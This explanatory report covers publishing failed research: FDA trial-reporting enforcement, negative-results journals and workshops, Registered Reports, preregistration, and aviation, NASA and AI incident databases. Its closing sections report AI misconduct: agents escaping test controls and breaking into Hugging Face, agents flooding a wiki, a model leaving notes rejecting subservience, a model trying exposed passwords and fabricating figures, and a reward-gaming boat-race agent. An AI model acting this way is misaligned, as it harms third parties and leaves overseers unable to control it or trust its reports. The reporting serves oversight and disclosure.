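Journal editors can easily compare a paper with the trial's registry entry during review. Yet Turner and colleagues note that many journals that officially support the editors' rule on registration still publish trials registered late or not at all. They would prefer journals to use Registered Reports, accepting or rejecting a study before its results exist.

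### How many results are missing

In spring 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely to be covered by the law had no results in the registry. On 30 March it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have submitted results that had not yet passed the library's quality check. *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, says the agency did not disclose what period it had examined or how many of the trials involved drugs rather than devices.

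An earlier study, *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024), put the share lower, at 23%, or more than 4,000 trials. Most of the researchers worked for Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement. The two counts may cover different sets of trials, so the difference between them does not show that reporting got worse.

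The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies far too often suppress unfavourable results. Lawyers who advise companies disagree. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) accept that this may happen in a few cases, but say the usual causes of non-reporting are missed deadlines, staff who leave, and confusion over whose job it was. Sometimes the sponsor has gone out of business. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two other lawyers say that researchers are often thinking about a journal article and do not know about the separate duty to use the registry.

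Some evidence supports lawyers who say their clients forgot to report, though the lawyers have an interest in saying so. If concealment for profit were the main cause, large companies should have the worst record. Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, reports in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies generally do better than academic medical centres, probably because the companies have departments that handle such obligations. An earlier study, described in CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting, study says*, found that only 17 of 40 leading US research universities had fully complied.

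The FDA's 29.6% figure does not settle the dispute, because it includes all missing results, whether or not they were negative. Both explanations can also apply at once, since a busy team may be more likely to forget a deadline when the results are disappointing, much as the researchers in the TESS study lost interest in their null findings and moved on.

### Warnings, notices and fines

The FDA usually starts with a warning letter, called a pre-notice, and reviews the trial again after 30 days. If it decides that the sponsor has broken the law, it must send a formal notice of noncompliance. The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding. If the sponsor doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of the formal notice, it can owe up to $10,000 more for each further day, or about $3.65 million for a year. The government raises these amounts every year for inflation.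 The FDA can also ask a court for an injunction or seek criminal prosecution, and a university can lose federal research funding.

The FDA has rarely used these powers. Wicks and Clissold reported that, as of April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices shows no fine for any of the eight. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, tracks overdue trials and totals the fines the government could have charged. Turner and colleagues, citing that site, put the uncollected fines at more than $5 billion.

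In its 2024 letter, the FDA refused campaigners' requests to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to start imposing fines. The FDA explained that software can flag a trial that may be overdue, but staff must then read confidential documents to determine whether the law covers it. To impose a fine, the agency has to prove the violation before an administrative judge, and the sponsor can appeal twice. The FDA said it preferred to spend its limited staff time where it would most benefit public health.

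It also said that it prioritizes trials of products it has not approved, partly because its reviews of approved products are already public. This is a sensible choice for recording failures, since most failed drugs are unapproved.

The warnings work well when the FDA sends them. Curtin and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 57 pre-notices sent between 2013 and 2021 led to compliance. Sponsors that received a formal notice responded even faster. These numbers are small, and the sponsors the FDA chose to pursue may differ from the thousands it did not. But if most missing results are due to neglect, a letter is often enough, and the low number of letters matters more than the absence of fines.

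Enforcement can take years even when it succeeds. Acceleron Pharma finished a trial of a cancer drug, dalantercept, in June 2017 and missed its 2018 deadline for reporting the results. The FDA sent a warning in July 2020 and, when the company ignored it, a formal notice in April 2021, the first under a law that was then almost 14 years old. By the end of 2023 the agency counted the case as resolved, along with the four others in which it had sent formal notices.

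In October 2026 the FDA sent two more formal notices, one to Duchesnay and one to Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Duchesnay had tested a drug for nausea in pregnant teenagers. In its earlier warning to the company, the FDA acknowledged that Duchesnay had entered results in the registry's system as recently as June 2022 but had never completed the submission. That looks more like a lapse than a plan to hide bad news, although the company left the submission unfinished for more than three years.

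The FDA signed its warning to Duchesnay 13 days before the mass letters of 30 March, so those letters did not prompt the Duchesnay notice. The agency does not appear to have published how many of the 3,000 trials have had results added since.

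## Journals, workshops and Registered Reports: finding a place to publish failure

No law like the one for clinical trials covers most research, so researchers publish a dead end only if they want to and can find someone to print it. Many expect that they won't find anyone. Some editors and conference organisers have responded by setting up journals and workshops that welcome failures. Others accept studies for publication before the results are known.

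### A journal for negative results

In 2002 BioMed Central, a publisher of free online journals, launched the Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine. Alzforum's *That Should Have Worked! Where to Publish?* recommended it to scientists whose experiments had not turned out as expected even though they "had all the right controls". Other scientists reviewed its articles, and PubMed, the main index of medical papers, listed them. The journal stopped publishing in September 2017. The publisher's archive shows 15 articles in the last volume and gives no reason for the closure.

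One possible reason is that the publisher had found another place to publish such papers. In February of that year, BioMed Central (2017) announced that its journal BMC Research Notes would focus on null results, single experiments and other work without a suitable outlet, from all scientific and clinical fields. The timing is consistent with one decision having led to the other, but doesn't prove it.

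Similar ventures in computer science also faded. Karl and colleagues report that the online journal Interesting Negative Results in Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning has seen little activity in recent years, and that a special issue of the magazine SIGKDD Explorations on unexpected results had no successor.

A journal like this removes the fear of rejection, but its authors still get little credit. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, cite evidence that clinical trials with negative results receive two to ten times fewer citations than those with positive results. A journal that publishes only negative results will probably have a low citation average, which hiring and promotion committees often look at. Researchers who could publish a failure in an ordinary journal therefore have a reason to do so, which leaves the specialist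 journal with fewer strong papers.

Some ordinary journals have made room for failures. The Journal of Cerebral Blood Flow and Metabolism opened a section for negative results, with a one-page summary of up to 500 words in the print edition. People who work on the subject are more likely to see a failure there than in a journal that collects negative results from unrelated subjects.

### Two machine learning workshops

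Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Many conferences also host workshops, which are short meetings on one theme with their own papers and less strict review. Two workshops devoted to failure began in 2020, and both were still active in 2026.

In 2020 the organisers of I Can't Believe It's Not Better preferred papers that explained why a method had failed, but they did not insist on it if the authors could show why the failure mattered to others. By 2026 they wanted more. In the call for papers for that year's I Can't Believe It's Not Better, they asked authors for four things:

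- the problem, with its assumptions and the improvement hoped for;
- a solution from earlier work, with the conditions under which it should succeed;
- what happened, with error bars, the computing budget, and details of the data and random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run);
- an investigation of the cause, backed by diagnostic experiments.

The workshop met in April 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026) lists about three dozen papers in the programme. The organisers invited work on alignment, including failures of safety training, so alignment researchers already have at least one place to send a negative result.

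The other workshop is the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing), whose organisers planned a seventh edition for October 2026 in Budapest. In their call for papers, they say that researchers waste time and effort because they cannot learn what others have already tried. They are especially interested in failures of methods that many practitioners would think reasonable to try. This is a good test of whether a record will save anyone work. They also accept simple baselines that do suspiciously well, proofs that a method should not work, and results that change with the hardware or the random seed. For 2026 they asked authors to name the paper that first reported success, so that both sides could discuss the failure.

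Both workshops are small, and together they publish around 50 papers a year in a field that produces thousands every month. An online archive of language research lists 15 to 26 items for each edition of the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* from 2020 to 2025, 118 in total, though some may be editors' introductions. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* reviewed 43 papers in 2025 and accepted about 70%. Karl and colleagues argue that one general workshop a year gives most researchers no realistic chance of publishing a failure, and that each branch of machine learning needs its own.

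### A negative result written by an AI system

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners used the workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better to test The AI Scientist, a system that proposes a research idea, writes and runs the code, and then writes the paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three papers the system had written. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of ten, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as arranged beforehand.

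The experiment was an easier test than it may sound, because people chose the three papers from a larger number the system had produced, and the workshop accepted most submissions. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that the organisers skipped the final stage of review, in which they could still have rejected the paper. The organisers did tell the team that they would very likely have accepted it.

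The paper reported a failed attempt to help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, using arithmetic expressions as the test. The AI Scientist added a training penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not significantly improve results and sometimes made training worse. The reviewers praised the paper's clear explanation of why the idea had not worked.

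When the team later checked the code, they found roughly 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. A network can memorize answers to questions it saw in training, so this was a poor test of how well it handled new ones, and a useful penalty could have looked useless. The paper also left unclear which part of the network the penalty acted on. The reviewers did not mention the overlap. They mainly criticized the paper for not justifying the idea enough and for testing only one kind of network, and only on artificial tasks.

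Systems like this can reduce the work of writing up a failure, but not of checking it. Lu and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm reviewers, and a workshop that accepts failures would have to check the code as well as the text to catch a fault like this one.

### How a Registered Report works

Journals and workshops for failures depend on researchers still wanting to write up a project after its results have disappointed them. With a Registered Report, the journal decides whether to accept the study before anyone knows the results, while the researchers are still keen.

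Peer review of a Registered Report has two stages. In Stage 1, the authors submit their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, along with any preliminary data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and their advice is more useful than usual because the authors have not yet run the experiment. If the plan is good enough, the journal gives it "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish the final paper whether or not the results support the hypotheses. The authors then usually deposit the approved plan in a repository, publicly or under a temporary embargo, and carry out the study.

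In Stage 2 of a Registered Report, authors submit the same plan with the results and a discussion added. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the evidence justifies the conclusions. They may not reopen debate about the theory or methods, and the editor may not reject the paper because of its results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for brain researchers, authors can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval.

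Researchers can also include unplanned analyses in a Registered Report, as long as they label them. Under this format, the researchers in Hampton's lorcainide trial could have reported the nine deaths as an unplanned finding in a paper the journal had already agreed to print.

In 1966, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed judging research by its procedures alone. The European Journal of Parapsychology, which covered research on claimed psychic powers, published articles this way from 1976 to 1992. The modern format, Registered Reports, began in 2013 at the brain research journal *Cortex* and two psychology journals. Chambers and Tzavella counted 295 journals that offered it, but only 81 had published a completed report, for a total of 483 articles. The number of journals that offer the format is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers use it.

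Registered Reports take longer to start because researchers have to wait for the first review before collecting data. Many journals also require large samples so that a null result will be informative. Chambers and Tzavella wondered whether these demands would deter junior researchers, who have less money and time. Doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers were the first authors of 77% of 141 Stage 1 submissions to four journals, so the format does not seem to exclude them.

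### How often the hypothesis fails

Journals accept Registered Reports before the results exist, so these papers should contain more failures if publication bias hides them elsewhere. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that the format reduces publication bias, false positives or both, but the comparison does not establish the cause.

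Chambers and Tzavella describe two ways in which selection could produce part of the gap. Authors who know the journal will publish their paper whatever the result may choose riskier hypotheses. Researchers who volunteer for the format may also be more careful than their colleagues, and would have reported their failures honestly in any kind of article. These caveats are more credible because Chambers, who helped to launch Registered Reports at *Cortex*, had a reason to play them down.

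The TESS survey experiments from the earlier study by Franco and colleagues provide a rough check on the 44% figure for Registered Reports. That archive lists every study, so publication bias cannot distort it, and 41% of its studies had strong results. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that psychologists' and political scientists' hypotheses fail about half the time or more when all the results are visible.

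At the publication rates in the same archive, unpublished studies would explain only part of the gap. In TESS, a study with a null result was about a third as likely to reach a journal as one with a strong result. Suppose that 44 of every 100 psychology studies support their first hypothesis, and that journals publish all of those but only a third of the other 56, or about 19. Readers would then see 44 successes among 63 papers, which is 70%. The share would reach 96% only if journals published about two of the 56 failures. Failures in psychology may go unpublished far more often than those in TESS, or researchers writing ordinary papers may also turn failures into successes, for example by changing the hypothesis after seeing the data. Differences in the hypotheses tested could account for the rest.

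Other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* describes one study in which 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of others had positive results, and another in which the figures were 48% and 66%. Both studies included ordinary preregistered papers as well as Registered Reports. A journal can still reject an ordinary preregistered paper after seeing the results, so one would expect a smaller gap. But the share of positive results in papers without preregistration also ranges from 66% to 96% across the three studies, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which papers researchers sample and how they count positive results.

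In a larger comparison, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers. The Registered Reports again had fewer supported hypotheses. O'Mahony also checked 12 papers of each kind for hypotheses rewritten after the results were known, and found signs of this only in the ordinary papers. The sample for that check was small, and matching papers cannot remove differences between the people who wrote them.

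Citation rates for the two kinds of article differed little in O'Mahony's sample, but within each kind, papers with more positive findings were cited more. A Registered Report guarantees that a failure will appear in print, but a researcher whose hypothesis fails can still expect less credit than one whose hypothesis succeeds.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers already test their models on data the models have not seen, so preregistration seems less necessary than in psychology. They fit models to a training set, choose among them using a validation set, and measure the chosen model once on a test set. The method fails if someone sees a poor test score and adjusts the model, because the next score will overstate the model's performance.

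Researchers can also mislead themselves before they reach the test set. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model can predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, because hardly any posts do, but a model built from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. A researcher who tries both versions could publish the first as a success and discard the second.

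To prevent this, Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part form. Before training, researchers write down the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before testing, they record the final model and its settings, say whether they have already seen the test data, and list any changes to the original plan. Six doctoral students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using survey data to predict depression in teenagers, and five saw clear value in it. When asked what they would do if the test score was lower than expected, three described returning to the test data in ways that would bias the result unless they reported it. Six students are too few to show how common this is, but all of them did machine learning research and had just heard why the form mattered.

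The form involves no journal, so it can expose a missing result without giving anyone a place to publish it. Other researchers tried something closer to a Registered Report. After an earlier trial at a computer vision conference, they ran a workshop in 2020 at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. They reviewed proposals without results, and authors ran the experiments after acceptance. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 finished papers. The next year's organisers promised on their website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, to publish reasonable ideas even if they did not work, and accepted ten proposals. At least three led to published results, which appear in the dblp bibliography's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). The dblp page for the series, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*,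 lists no later edition.

Karl and colleagues partly blame the speed of the field, and the 2021 timetable shows why it is an obstacle. Authors submitted proposals in September, heard back in late October and had until May to send in their results. Someone with the same idea could have run the experiments in September and, if they worked, aimed for the more prestigious main track of a conference. The workshop was therefore most attractive to people who expected to fail or who cared about the principle.

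Karl and colleagues also point out that researchers need flexibility because much of the work is exploratory. They try something, look at the result and decide what to try next, so they may not have a fixed hypothesis to register. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) gives this as a reason why copying the practice from epidemiology would probably be impractical. It suggests regularly releasing new data, or changing which data are used for testing, so that nobody can keep adjusting a model to the same test.

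Outsiders can also rarely tell whether a machine learning researcher planned a study before running it. The researcher may be able to run an experiment overnight on a public dataset and then "propose" it, so reviewers would have to trust that the plan came first. A drug company, by comparison, cannot quietly run a trial on thousands of patients before registering it. The problem is smaller for large training runs, which take weeks and cost too much to repeat, so preregistration in machine learning has the best chance of working for those.

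Interest in preregistration has continued. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) gives arguments for and against requiring it in natural language processing. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) notes that a journal on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, accepts preregistered studies.

Karl and colleagues suggest a faster version. Authors would finish the work as usual, then submit the paper with the results removed. Reviewers would judge the idea and the experimental design, then see the results in a second round. At least 13 journals, mostly in psychology and management, already do something similar. Chambers and Tzavella point out that reviewers see the design too late to improve it, and that authors can still pick their best analysis before submitting. The format may still be worthwhile for machine learning,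 because it adds almost no time for authors and protects a good experiment from being rejected for its result.

### Four objections to publishing failures

Karl and colleagues wrote their position paper to change what reviewers reward. They argue that reviewers judge a new method mainly by whether it predicts better than existing ones, because this is easy to measure, even though it is weak evidence that the method is useful. As evidence they cite a review of machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The review identified 2,212 studies, examined the most promising 62 closely, and concluded that none of the models was of clinical use.

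One of the four objections they answer is that negative results would lower the quality of published research. They accept that the average paper reporting an improvement probably has more impact than the average paper without one, and they don't want failures to make up most of the literature. But they think reviewers should judge an experiment's design and analysis as well as its score.

Other objections are that researchers would learn to please reviewers in new ways, such as by following fashionable topics, and that only certain failures would get published, perhaps those that fit a popular story. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results already have both problems and that good reviewers can deal with them. This reply is weak, because their main complaint is that reviewers take shortcuts. They also want reviewers to favour surprising failures, which is sensible, since a paper on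 an obviously hopeless idea would be of little use. But the published failures would then not be a fair sample either. Readers could use them to avoid particular mistakes, but not to estimate how often a type of method fails.

Some of Karl and colleagues' proposals avoid the problem of review. The winners of a machine learning contest often get a guaranteed paper, so organisers can ask them to include what they tried before the winning entry. The organisers of a 2022 contest on wildlife photographs did this. Any successful paper can also include a few lines on what did not work. Karl and colleagues advise against giving papers higher marks for this, because authors might then invent failures to report.

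### Bad idea or bad tuning?

The hardest objection to publishing failures is that a failure may reflect poor tuning, the wrong test problem or a bug. Karl and colleagues reply that luck can produce a small success too. But a lucky success is easier to correct, because other people will use the method and find that it doesn't help. When a method fails because of bad settings, most people who read the paper will leave the method alone, so nobody discovers the mistake.

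Hofman and colleagues note that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than the baselines they compare it with. This bias makes a reported failure more convincing when the new method was the researchers' own, because they wanted it to succeed and probably tried hard. They may have had less reason to persist with somebody else's method. Yet tests of other people's methods are easier to publish, and reviewers may be asking for less evidence in these cases when they should ask for more.

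Authors can't test every setting, but they can make poor tuning an unlikely explanation for a failure. They should report which settings they tried, how many, and how much computing they used, and allow the baseline the same amount. It also helps to show how the best score changed during the search. If the score stopped improving halfway through, a longer search of the same kind would probably not have made the method work. If it was still rising at the end, they have shown only that the method needs more tuning than they could do.

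Researchers who report a failed method also need to show that their code works. If the method succeeded in an earlier paper, they can first reproduce that success and then move to the setting where it fails. For a new method, they can build a simple problem that it should solve. When the method is someone else's, they can also ask its developers to check the code, as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did.

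Error bars determine how much a null result rules out. Suppose a method would be worth using if it raised accuracy by two percentage points. If the error bars on the gain from repeated runs span −0.5 to 0.7 points, the method is not good enough in that setting. If they span −3 to 3.2 points, the experiment was too noisy to tell, and the authors should say so rather than report that the method failed.

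The most informative evidence concerns the mechanism. The AI Scientist's penalty was meant to make a network's representations steadier, which in turn was meant to help it handle new combinations. A researcher can measure the two steps separately. If the representations did not become steadier, the penalty was too weak or the code was wrong, and the idea is still untested. If they did become steadier but the network handled new combinations no better, that is evidence against the idea, at least for that kind of network, provided the test contains new combinations.

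The organisers of I Can't Believe It's Not Better now ask for most of this, including the computing budget, error bars and diagnostic experiments. These demands make a paper more reliable but also more work to write, and a researcher who has already lost a month on a failed idea may not want to spend another finding out why it failed. The organisers therefore also accept "tiny papers" of up to two pages, which need only describe a difficulty and the negative outcome. A tiny paper contains too little evidence to justify abandoning a method, but it can help the next team decide what to investigate first.

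## Incident databases: aviation, NASA and AI systems

Pilots, engineers and software developers notice many failures during their ordinary work. They do not usually write papers, but they can report the failures to a shared database. NASA runs one for aviation, which receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It also kept one for its own space projects, but few of the managers it was meant for found it useful.

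### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK*, no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines.

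The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had a reason to avoid it, since the FAA can also fine them or suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA recognised this and asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone.

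FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that governs the system, invites reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and "any other person". They can describe something that went wrong or, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a hazard that has not yet caused trouble.

When Linda Connell directed the system, she told InvestigateWest, a non-profit newsroom, that about ten part-time experts, many of them former pilots and controllers, reviewed every report within three days. They fully processed only 20% of the reports, which meant contacting the person who had filed the report, writing a summary and posting it in a public database. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it releases anything. After that, nobody can trace a report back to its author, so the analysts have to ask their questions early.

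If a report describes a hazard that somebody could fix, NASA can send an alert to whoever is responsible. Suppose a pilot reports that a new sign hides the entrance to a taxiway. NASA can tell the airport but cannot order it to move the sign. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) gives a forecast of about 243 alerts for that year, or roughly one for every 400 reports, so the system requires a lot of reading. The number of alerts does not measure how many hazards anyone removed. Connell said that the system's funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept rising.

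### What a pilot gets in return

Reporting takes a pilot some time and, without protection, could lead to the loss of a licence. The FAA therefore offers two kinds of protection. Its regulations forbid it to use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, for instance from radar, a pilot who reported the event to NASA within ten days can usually avoid the penalty.

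The protection from penalties covers only inadvertent violations, and only if the event does not suggest that the pilot is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years. According to Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*, a law firm's note on the rules, the FAA waives only the penalty, so the finding that the pilot broke the rules still stands. A second mistake within five years could therefore bring the full penalty. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

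The researchers in the TESS study had little to gain from writing up a null result. A pilot who reports a mistake also mainly helps other people, but gets something valuable in return. The FAA gives up little by offering this reward, because without the report it might never have learned of the event.

### Why the reports cannot give rates

The same reward affects what people report. A pilot who has just strayed from an assigned altitude has a strong reason to file a report, while one who notices a confusing chart would file only out of goodwill. The database can show that a certain mistake happens and how, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

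Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In 2023 the number of reports was on course to be 52% higher than in 2020. This was because most of the air traffic lost to the pandemic in 2020 had returned, and doesn't mean that flying had become 52% more dangerous.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) met this problem in a separate programme that it runs for charter operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the January figure and that training had since improved safety, but also that members might be reporting less. According to the same review, NASA's system received about 11,000 reports a month in the first half of 2025, but this number alone is not evidence that flying was safe or unsafe. An airline that wants to know how often incidents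 happen has to measure that another way, such as by checking the flight recorders on every flight.

### The lessons NASA did not read

In late 1999 NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in under three months. Investigators feared that project teams were not using lessons from earlier missions, although NASA had a database for this purpose, the Lessons Learned Information System. It began on paper in 1992 and went online in 1994. A "lesson" could come from a success or a failure. Under NASA's rules, managers were to consult the system before major milestones and add any significant lessons of their own.

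Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, to find out whether this was happening. The GAO surveyed all of NASA's programme and project managers and published the results in GAO's *NASA* (2002):

| What managers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had not heard of the system before the survey | 27% |
| Had submitted a lesson in the past two years | 23% |
| Had not submitted a lesson in the past two years | 43% |
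| Could not get the right lessons at the right time | 58% |
| Found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time | 53% |

Some of the reasons were practical. The system held more than 900 lessons on all kinds of subjects, and managers struggled to find the few that applied to them. One official said it took about two weeks to go through them all. Nobody checked whether old lessons still held, so they stayed in the database indefinitely. Managers suggested that NASA send out alerts or a lesson of the month so people would not have to search.

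Other managers worried that admitting a mistake would make them look like bad project managers. One said that people "are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up". Unlike a pilot's report, a manager's lesson went through the manager's own organisation and brought no protection or reward. One NASA centre, Langley, had begun to reward scientists when somebody else used knowledge they had shared. This is a clever rule because it rewards useful lessons rather than large numbers of them, but the rest of the agency had nothing like it.

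NASA accepted the GAO's recommendations and made the database easier to search. Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects that NASA had launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the system, but only six of them described it as useful. One of the other ten had found nothing helpful but could say "we had checked this box". Twelve of the 28 had contributed a lesson. Making the database easier to search had clearly not been enough to make it useful to most of these managers, though the two surveys asked different groups different questions and so cannot show whether use rose or fell.

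From 2006 to 2009, NASA as a whole added only about 20 lessons a year. The number rose to 94 in 2010, when the Kennedy Space Center contributed 78 from the space shuttle programme.

The auditors found several causes. Only ten of the 28 managers knew that NASA's rules required them to contribute. Until 2007 NASA had asked for lessons throughout a project, but after that it asked for them only at the end. By then the early managers had often left, and nobody remembered what had gone wrong in the design phase. One manager said that writing up lessons was in effect unpaid work on projects already short of time and money, and that NASA broke up the team soon after launch. Others thought their spacecraft were too unusual for anyone else to learn from.

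A lesson was also supposed to go through several reviews. A committee at the author's centre was meant to check it, with an expert if necessary, and add a recommendation, but four of the ten centres had no such committee. Staff then had to clear the lesson for patents, export controls, legal problems and publicity before sending it to headquarters for another review.

Spending more on the system did not reliably produce more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, though some of its money paid for activities that served the whole agency. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's own process for collecting lessons, which applied to all its projects, probably mattered more than the budget.

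The auditors doubted that the system was worth the roughly $750,000 a year NASA spent on it. The chief engineer disagreed, but promised a new strategy and a chief knowledge officer to carry it out. NASA gave that job to Ed Hoffman, who ran its training academy for project managers, and in 2013 adopted a broader policy on sharing knowledge. These changes put somebody in charge, as the GAO had recommended in 2002, but did not by themselves give busy managers a reason to write up their mistakes.

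The aviation system and the one for NASA's project managers clearly differ in design. Pilots gain from reporting, do not have to confess to their employer, and can leave the reading and sorting to NASA's analysts. The project managers gained nothing from reporting, had reason to fear for their reputations, and had to search through hundreds of lessons themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because the aviation system can draw on everyone who works in American aviation, while NASA has only a small number of project managers. A large number of reports also does not prove that anyone learns from them.

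### Collections of AI failures

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is based partly on incident reporting in aviation. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started it with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose members include AI companies and universities. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes an incident, defined as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. One entry covers a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. By 2025 the database held more than 1,000 incidents.

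Aviation incident reports come from people who were there, whereas most entries in the AI Incident Database come from journalists, who seldom hear about a near miss inside a company and may not know what the engineers expected to happen. The database therefore covers publicly visible harm best.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also works from news reports. It separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), counts as a hazard because OpenAI had only warned about what its future models might do. An AI system wrote the explanation for this label. Because no harm had occurred, a rise in such entries could mean more danger, more warnings or just more press coverage.

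Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a more specialised list since 2018. It collects examples of specification gaming, in which a system meets a goal as written but not as intended. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

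Most of Krakovna's examples come from researchers' own experiments, so they include both what the designers wanted and what they rewarded. Someone designing a reward can read the list and check their own design for similar loopholes. The list cannot show how common such loopholes are, because researchers are more likely to share a funny or surprising example than a dull one.

### What OpenAI discloses, and who decides

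Some of the most serious failures happen inside AI companies, where outsiders cannot see them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped the controls on a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published an account of the attack but did not mention a related episode. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The day after the researchers' report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to set disclosure rules.

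OpenAI published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six new cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if the case is ready to disclose, or within 12 days if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which typically involve another organisation, take longer. Legal or security concerns can delay the details. Employees who think the teams have wrongly withheld a case can appeal to senior leaders.

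OpenAI thus makes every decision about its own failures. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework is voluntary, unlike the duty to post clinical trial results, so the company can keep a case secret. The right of appeal protects against an overcautious reviewer, but not against leaders who would rather keep quiet. The FAA had NASA collect the reports because people did not trust the regulator to do it. OpenAI has a different conflict of interest, since it chooses whether to publish reports that would embarrass it. The wiki episode became public only because outsiders found it.

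OpenAI has some reason to be open. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its reports would help shape common standards and regulation. Several of the cases are unflattering. OpenAI found 27 notes that a model had left during one training run, telling its future self to feel no "obligation to be subservient" to users. In another case, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county tried to use passwords that other people had exposed online, failed to find the figures and made them up.

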